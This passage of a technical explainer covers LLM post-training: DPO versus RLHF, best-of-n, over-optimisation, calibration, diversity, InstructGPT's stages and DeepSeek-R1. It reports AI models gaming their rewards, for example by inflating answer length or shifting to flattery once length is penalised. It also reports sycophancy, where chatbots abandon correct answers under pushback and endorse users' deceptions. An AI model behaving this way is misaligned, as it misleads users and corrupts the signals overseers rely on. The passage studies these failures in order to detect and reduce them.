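This is why prompting and fine-tuning matter for reinforcement learning. If a model nearly always answers a request with more requests, as GPT-3 did when asked to explain the moon landing, it produces few explanations to reinforce. Examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning on a few thousand written answers, can make explanations common, and reinforcement learning can then make the good ones more likely. Some developers start reinforcement learning directly from a base model, which can work if the model already succeeds often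 enough.

### Training on comparisons directly

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same formula to avoid both the reward model and the sampling. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

So any policy implies a reward for which it would be the best policy. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, which involves a sum over all possible answers. But in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer a labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss for the reward model becomes a loss for the policy:

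$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The three-answer example confirms this. With β = 1, the logarithm of the probability ratio is ln(0.34/0.10), or about 1.23, for answer C and ln(0.28/0.60), or about −0.77, for answer A. These values differ by 2, as do the two answers' rewards.

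At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and a few steps make the chosen answer 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the difference is 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11 and the loss falls to 0.64. The loss would fall by the same amount if both answers became less likely but the rejected one's probability shrank by a factor three times as large. Some developers guard against the chosen answer becoming less likely by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on it, though Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from this in their maths training, where the chosen answers' probabilities didn't drop much.

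DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and training finds the best possible policy. With a limited set of comparisons, they can produce different policies. DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, which may come from another model. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers and scoring them with the reward model, including answers unlike any in the comparisons. This can lead to better answers than any in the dataset, or to answers that the reward model scores too highly.

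### Picking the best of several answers

*Best-of-n sampling* doesn't change the model's parameters. For each request, the model writes $n$ answers, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. In the three-answer example with $n = 4$, the user gets answer C if it appears at all (probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34), answer A only if all four answers are A (probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), and otherwise answer B.

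The KL divergence from the original model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, assuming no two answers tie. This is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000, so even heavy sampling keeps the output fairly close to the original model's. The drawback is that the model must generate $n$ answers for every request. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning answers.

Best-of-n is also a way to test a reward model with little compute. If people don't prefer the answer the reward model picks from 16, there is little point in training against it. But a good result doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, as Malik and colleagues' tests showed.

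### Cost, stability and results

PPO needs four models running together: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pipeline "computationally brittle". DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and runs much like instruction fine-tuning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the training cost of PPO at 4 to 8 times that of the simpler methods.

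DPO is usually the steadier of the two, but according to the survey, mislabelled comparisons can distort the result. The best setting on one measure may also be a bad one on another. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), DPO reached its highest win rate against the original model, 64.5%, with a very low β of 0.01, but at that setting its average on general benchmarks was 1.5% below that of the paper's own method. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge until they changed an optimiser setting.

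Their experiments are the most useful recent comparison because they separate the choice of loss from the choice of data. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ran DPO in three ways. The offline version trained on answers sampled once, before training. The online version sampled new answers from the current policy at every step, and the semi-online version sampled them from a copy of the policy that they updated every few steps. They did separate training runs for maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and for ordinary requests, where an existing reward model scored them. The table shows accuracy on a maths test and results on two sets of chat requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where language models compared the trained model's answers with those of a fixed model.

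| Method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (copy updated every 10 steps) | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh answers made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on maths, and each did better on one of the two chat tests. Even answers from a copy of the model ten steps out of date brought most of the benefit, and using one lets the developer generate many answers in parallel. DPO also needs only two answers per prompt in each update, which takes less memory than GRPO's whole group.

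In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on school maths problems from GSM8K. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, instruction fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 83.9% and fine-tuning only 76.4%, barely above the model's 75.8% before training. Part of that reversal came from formatting, because the fine-tuned model lost 3.9 points on correct answers that the marking program couldn't read. GRPO took about six times as long as fine-tuning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Li did not run it on the largest model.

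Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO's loss. SimPO drops the reference model and corrects for answer length, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default. Li compared 19 variants with plain DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, using each variant's published settings and five runs each. None was significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons, though five runs could miss a real gain of a few points, and the best variant led DPO by 4.1. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, but it came first at 7 billion parameters. These results give little reason to choose a variant without testing it on the model in question. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the proposed variant beat DPO on AlpacaEval by only 0.55 points.

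None of these recent experiments includes PPO. For comparisons with PPO, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* relies on earlier research, including a study by Hamish Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8% and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. Yang also cites a 2023 comparison using AI feedback in which best-of-n, a simple baseline, did well against PPO.

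Yang also writes in the slides that almost all openly available models now use DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Lambert, however, writes that reinforcement learning still wins out over the simpler alternatives, though he admits that its advantage is hard to quantify. Lambert's view fits the leading models of 2026 better, since much of their training uses tasks with checkable answers, for which the model can keep generating new attempts. For a developer with a fixed set of good comparisons and modest computing power, plain DPO is a sensible first choice. If a program or a reliable reward model can score new answers, online training is worth the additional resources.

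### When the score rises and quality falls

All these methods raise a score that only approximates what people want. *Over-optimisation* (also called reward hacking) occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge answers at every point in dozens of training runs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90% of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

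The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers per request. With 60,000 answers, $d$ is about 3.2 and the gold score falls to 0.66. The researchers had chosen the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

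Noise in the reward model explains only part of this. If a proxy score is the true quality plus random noise of the same size, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. Such noise makes the improvement smaller but doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

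Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times didn't. Larger policies gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more.

The gold model is a convenient stand-in for people, but using it weakens the design. The proxies had the same architecture, so they may share its errors. And if labellers choose answers that only look good, the gold score can't reveal the problem.

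Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with $\ln M$, so doubling the data allows only about 0.7 more. They picked or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the exact numbers may not carry over to PPO.

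DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse beyond a certain distance from the reference model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

### Longer and longer answers

The most common way for a policy to increase its reward without giving better answers is to give longer ones. People often prefer the more detailed of two answers, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself, as the one that Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries did. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a reward model doubled the average length of its answers to Arena-Hard requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's own method, which rescales the rewards,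 improved the model's score about as much as GRPO or more without the extra length. The score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while answers averaged 1,178 tokens.

Training against a reward can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the final label was right, and the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some explanations had no content. This matters if someone needs the reasoning, such as a moderator who has to justify a decision and can't do that with a bare "True".

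### Spotting it and preventing it

The reward curve can't reveal over-optimisation, because it looks the same in a good run and a bad one. Developers have to watch other things:

- **The KL divergence from the reference model.** There is no universal safe value, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. It is most useful for comparing runs of the same method, for instance if quality peaked at a certain divergence last time.
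- **The length of the answers.** *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes the typical pattern as a median length that climbs steadily while the share of correct answers stays flat, often between steps 100 and 200. Repeated phrases are another symptom, as is a perfect score for format with no correct answers.
- **Human spot checks.** People compare answers from the current policy with earlier ones, without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, enough to notice a serious decline. The checks should cover facts as well as style.

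The simplest remedy is to stop at the best checkpoint instead of the last one. A stronger KL penalty may add little beyond this early stopping. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Still, *What Broke & Why* attributes highly repetitive answers to weak penalties and recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005.

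A better reward model raises the peak itself. One way to improve the reward model is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain it on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula, but didn't test, that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold score. Another way is to combine several reward models, so that a bad answer gets a high reward only if all of them overrate it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that this has worked in earlier research. However, models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of a 2023 paper that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

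To counter length bias, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. With a penalty of 0.1 points per 100 tokens, a 600-token answer loses 0.6 points. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit another, so a policy that can no longer gain from length may become more confident or more flattering instead. The paper recommends measuring length, confidence and flattery after such a fix. For DPO, the 2024 study of direct methods found that a length correction didn't stop over-optimisation and might make it worse. Lanchantin and colleagues left the reward unchanged and chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted score, which worked well in their tests.

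Sources disagree on whether to average the loss over the tokens of each answer. *What Broke & Why* suggests this to keep long answers from counting for more. Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable with this kind of averaging, and suspected that it biases the model towards short answers.

Rewards that a program can check offer better protection where they exist. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on chat requests, scored by a reward model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained it on both chat and maths, with a program checking the maths, its accuracy reached 57.3%, and it did slightly better on chat than with chat training alone.

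## How behaviour changes from stage to stage

The drop in maths accuracy after chat-only training shows that developers need more than one score to see what a stage of training has changed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 InstructGPT paper, compares a base model, the same model with a good prompt, a fine-tuned model and an RLHF model on many measures. The comparison is a good place to start, although the models are long obsolete.

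### InstructGPT, one stage at a time

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the pairs, then used PPO to train the language model against it on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT. For the largest model, fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing power of pretraining, and reinforcement learning took 1.6%.

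To give the base model a fair chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a few-shot prompt to put before customers' requests, and the team kept the version whose outputs got the highest reward. Labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with this prompt, then the fine-tuned model, then the RLHF models. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and to the fine-tuned model about 73% of the time.

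Human raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because the smaller model more reliably answered the request. It was not more capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short text, it scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%.

The choice of training answers mattered as well as the stage. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, and labellers rated the resulting models about as highly as prompted GPT-3 and below the model fine-tuned on the contractors' answers. Classification and question answering, which are common in those collections, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

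### Truthfulness and toxicity

On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only what the prompt contains, GPT-3 made something up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Those figures compare the model before fine-tuning with the model after RLHF, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF. Chip Huyen pointed out in a 2023 essay on RLHF that, in the InstructGPT paper's chart, the fine-tuned model made things up less often than the RLHF models did.

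On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters found a significant but small improvement with RLHF. An automatic judge found a much larger one, rating 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, 27% of the fine-tuned model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

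How the models compare on toxicity depends on the instructions in the prompt. When told to continue a text respectfully, the largest GPT-3 had an average toxicity score of 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196, so fine-tuning brought nearly all of the improvement. Without that instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When the models were told to produce biased output, the scores were 0.285, 0.256 and 0.400 respectively. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Tests of social stereotypes showed no improvement over GPT-3.

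### What the model got worse at

Ouyang and colleagues call the loss of performance on other tasks an *alignment tax*. The table shows scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
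| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether a statement follows from a passage) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Scores on SQuADv2 and translation fell mostly during reinforcement learning, whereas scores on DROP fell mostly during fine-tuning. However, when the prompt included solved examples, the fine-tuned model scored 35.9 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. The fine-tuned model could evidently still do the task, but had probably lost the habit of answering in the expected form. The RLHF model scored only 27.8 even with examples, so it seems more likely to have lost some of its ability to do the task.

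The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which amounts to adding a term to the objective $J(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big].$$

The new term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, and γ sets its weight. Setting γ to 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. Adding the term roughly doubled the training time but had little effect on labellers' ratings. The models that OpenAI called InstructGPT were trained with it.

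As an alternative, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty. In tests on the smallest model, they raised the penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but the performance losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it probably didn't penalize most of the changes that harmed tasks such as translation.

### What this comparison leaves open

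The contractors whose answers and rankings were used to train InstructGPT also supplied many of the ratings used to evaluate it. A high rating might therefore mean only that the model had learned these 40 people's tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. They also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting which answers labellers preferred fell only from 72.4% for the labellers used in training to 69.6% for the others.

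These checks make it unlikely that the model fits only 40 individuals. They provide little evidence about wider groups, because the second set of contractors came from the same two hiring platforms. Neither group wrote the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what the customers wanted.

The fine-tuned model in these comparisons differs from the one that reinforcement learning started from. It was trained on 16 passes through the contractors' answers, while the starting model for PPO was trained on two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Some of the difference between the "fine-tuned" and "RLHF" columns may therefore come from the fine-tuning recipe. The RLHF models also used human rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, which the fine-tuned model did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the additional human work.

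### Variety

When a chatbot is asked for a story ten times, the ten stories often have a good deal in common. For a while, this was blamed mostly on RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than fine-tuned ones, but that their outputs were much less varied. The comparison started with models that were already fine-tuned, so it couldn't show how much variety had been lost by then.

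Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety by the *branching factor*, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the branching factor is

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right).$$

The entropy of a distribution is the sum of $-p \ln p$ over its options. For a single step with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, as in "So long and thanks for", the entropy is about 1.21. The branching factor is then $e^{1.21} \approx 3.4$, which means the four options leave as much uncertainty as 3.4 equally likely ones. The base versions of Llama models typically had a branching factor two to five times as high as the post-trained versions. At the start of an answer, it could be as high as 12 for the base version, compared with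 1.2 for the post-trained one.

The OLMo-2 models come with checkpoints from each stage, so Yang and colleagues could measure how much each stage reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, instruction fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. So the stage that narrows the output more can differ even between models in the same family.

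In a second set of public checkpoints, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and then DPO and PPO each lowered it to 2.17. These differences compound with each token, so at those averages the number of plausible ten-token continuations falls by a factor of about 230 in fine-tuning and by a further factor of about 2 in preference training.

A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers kept more of the variety in its output. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh answers expose the model to options a fixed dataset would miss. This explanation is doubtful because PPO also trains on fresh answers and narrowed the output as much as ordinary DPO did. The modified DPO also repeatedly replaced its reference model, which may matter more.

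Narrower output can help someone who wants one right answer. When Yang and colleagues switched from cautious to unrestricted sampling on science and maths questions from the MMLU exam, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the post-trained version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Narrower output is a drawback for someone who wants twenty ideas for a novel, and raising the temperature helps less than it would with a base model.

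*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the dissertation of that study's first author, Chenghao Yang, describes a partial remedy called BACO, which chooses at each token between a base model and its post-trained counterpart. The user can set a threshold that trades quality against variety. BACO achieved better combinations of quality and variety than either model alone.

### Did the sameness come from pretraining?

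Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared the meanings of answers rather than their tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models after fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of RLVR. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with a score of 1 meaning that two lists point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions. The later stages raised it only modestly, and the questions with the most uniform answers were largely the same at every stage.

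To see whether fine-tuning had caused this, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 of LIMA's examples plus 30 examples of metaphors. They then tested it on time, doubt, hope, language and nostalgia, which none of the examples covered. The model still tended to use one particular image for most of these topics, such as a river for time.

They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When it used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new metaphors, compared with 1–12% when it used the sixth most common image. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect, and the model kept writing about rivers.

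The base models could also produce uniform output without further training. When the prompt introduced a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 compared time to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When the researchers began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, converged on a thief. Fortier and colleagues conclude that these preferences come from pretraining and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them.

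The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they let a small post-trained model supply a word wherever a large base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped sharply afterwards. The second half is too strong. The model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven repetitions, and a commercial dataset with millions of examples can easily repeat an idea that often. The most common image also changed for some topics between the base model, the fine-tuned one and Meta's chat version. Training can therefore alter what a model converges on, even if the tendency to converge predates it.

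DPO also had a substantial effect on OLMo-2's branching factor in one study but only a slight effect on similarity of meaning in the other. The studies used different models, and a model can lose many alternative wordings without its ideas becoming more similar. Fortier and colleagues also chose questions known to produce uniform answers, which left less room for a later stage to make them more uniform.

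### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on part of the MMLU exam rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. The average next-token loss, $-0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$, is lowest when the model gives A a probability $p$ of 0.7, so pretraining favours calibration. Reinforcement learning favours whichever answer has the higher reward. If the reward model gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.3, and the KL-penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of A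 by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The model's probability for A then rises from 70% to about 99%, although the evidence hasn't changed.

The GPT-4 charts show only the start and end of the process, but the InstructGPT data suggest that fine-tuning can make a model overconfident before any reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly the largest models split their probability between two versions of a sentence, one of which expresses a stereotype. An even split would have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy was 0.41 for GPT-3 (a split of about 92 to 8), 0.24 for the fine-tuned model (about 96 to 4), 0.33 after RLHF, and 0.41 after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in.

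This measures confidence, not whether it is justified. But the fine-tuned model's loss on held-out answers began to rise after the first of its 16 passes through the data, a common sign of overconfidence. The researchers kept training because labellers' ratings were still improving, though people who judge single answers can't see the probabilities behind them.

Later research found that much of the information about uncertainty survives post-training. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that raising the temperature largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models stated in words was better calibrated than their probabilities.

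The reward can also ask for calibration. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers made calibration worse. They had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time loses least by stating 0.7. Calibration improved with no loss of accuracy, so the damage comes from what the reward leaves out and not from reinforcement learning as such.

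### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A related weakness is accepting a question's false premise. In an example from the InstructGPT paper, InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it offered several theories, some of which it attributed to experts. Plain GPT-3 also accepted the premise, answering with a remark about the essence of enlightenment, so RLHF didn't create the problem.

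Evidence on the earlier stages supports the same conclusion. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short user biography that included political views, then asked a political question. Larger models agreed with the user more often, and the rate was similar with and without RLHF. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction fine-tuning increased this kind of agreement in Google's PaLM models.

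Preference training can make a model more sycophantic, because people like agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five chatbots and found all of them sycophantic. When a user questioned a correct answer, the chatbots often apologised and changed it. In a set of human preference comparisons, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Training against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before that training.

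In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI first said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In May, its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

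OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. The sycophancy was over-optimisation in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the trial couldn't catch it because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the reward did.

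When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies on a targeted test had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence about other situations. In a 2025 study of 11 leading models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. Both evaluations tested finished products, so neither shows which stage of training is responsible for the sycophancy.

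### How to compare stages fairly

To attribute a change in behaviour to a stage, a researcher needs the models from immediately before and after that stage. Most companies release only the final model, so the best material comes from open projects such as OLMo and Tülu, which publish intermediate checkpoints. The training details are worth reading first, because the next stage may not have started from the published fine-tuned model, as was the case with InstructGPT.

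All the checkpoints should get the same questions and sampling settings, each with the chat template it learned. Measuring variety requires several answers to each question. Fortier and colleagues' 50 answers per question give 1,225 pairs to compare, or 122,500 over 100 questions. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor tends to fall as an answer goes on, even in base models writing random strings, so a stage that only lengthens answers will appear to reduce variety. Comparing only the first 200 tokens of every answer avoids this.

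The base model is the hardest to include in a comparison. Given only a question, it may produce more questions, which would count as variety but not a useful kind. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, its answers may converge almost as much as a chatbot's. Fortier and colleagues therefore left base models out of their main comparison and tested them separately with several prompts. A sensible baseline is a base model with two or three carefully developed prompts. The researcher should report the results for every prompt, because the gap between them shows how much of training's apparent effect a few words in the prompt can produce.

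When people judge the answers, they should not be the labellers who supplied the training data, and they shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. A researcher can also test whether preference training made the difference, and not just more data, by continuing ordinary fine-tuning of the fine-tuned model on the answers that labellers chose. If that model changes as much as the one trained with DPO or PPO, the change probably came from the new answers and not the method.

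## Skipping, reordering and repeating the stages

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers a model already writes occasionally, so developers usually fine-tune first to make good answers common. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning can work on a strong enough base model without fine-tuning first.

### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

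Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human-written solutions would limit the strategies the model could find. A prompt partly replaced it. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with tags around each part, and ended where the assistant's turn begins.

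Programs computed two rewards (RLVR), one for a correct result, such as a matching maths answer or code that passes its tests, and one for using the tags. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers to the same question. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Partway through one solution, the model wrote that it had reached an "aha moment". Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that it was developing strategies by itself.

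The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), helps explain this. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. The base model had also seen a lot of worked reasoning in its pretraining text, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero is an exception to the usual order, but it still depended on the model succeeding often enough at the start. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains at least one right answer 93% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, that falls to 15%. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve results on AIME. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same approach later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised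 in mathematics. It reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its developer's instruction-tuned version.

### Why R1 put fine-tuning back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its final reply contained only the bare answer. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. To make a usable chatbot, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in four steps:

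1. **Fine-tuning on thousands of chains of thought.** DeepSeek sampled them from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. (Lambert puts the number at over 100,000, but DeepSeek's own paper says thousands.)
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.** An additional reward, the share of words in the target language, discouraged language mixing. It slightly lowered programming scores in a test on a smaller model.
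3. **Fine-tuning on 804,745 examples.** About 600,000 were reasoning examples that DeepSeek sampled from the model after step 2 and filtered for correctness. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
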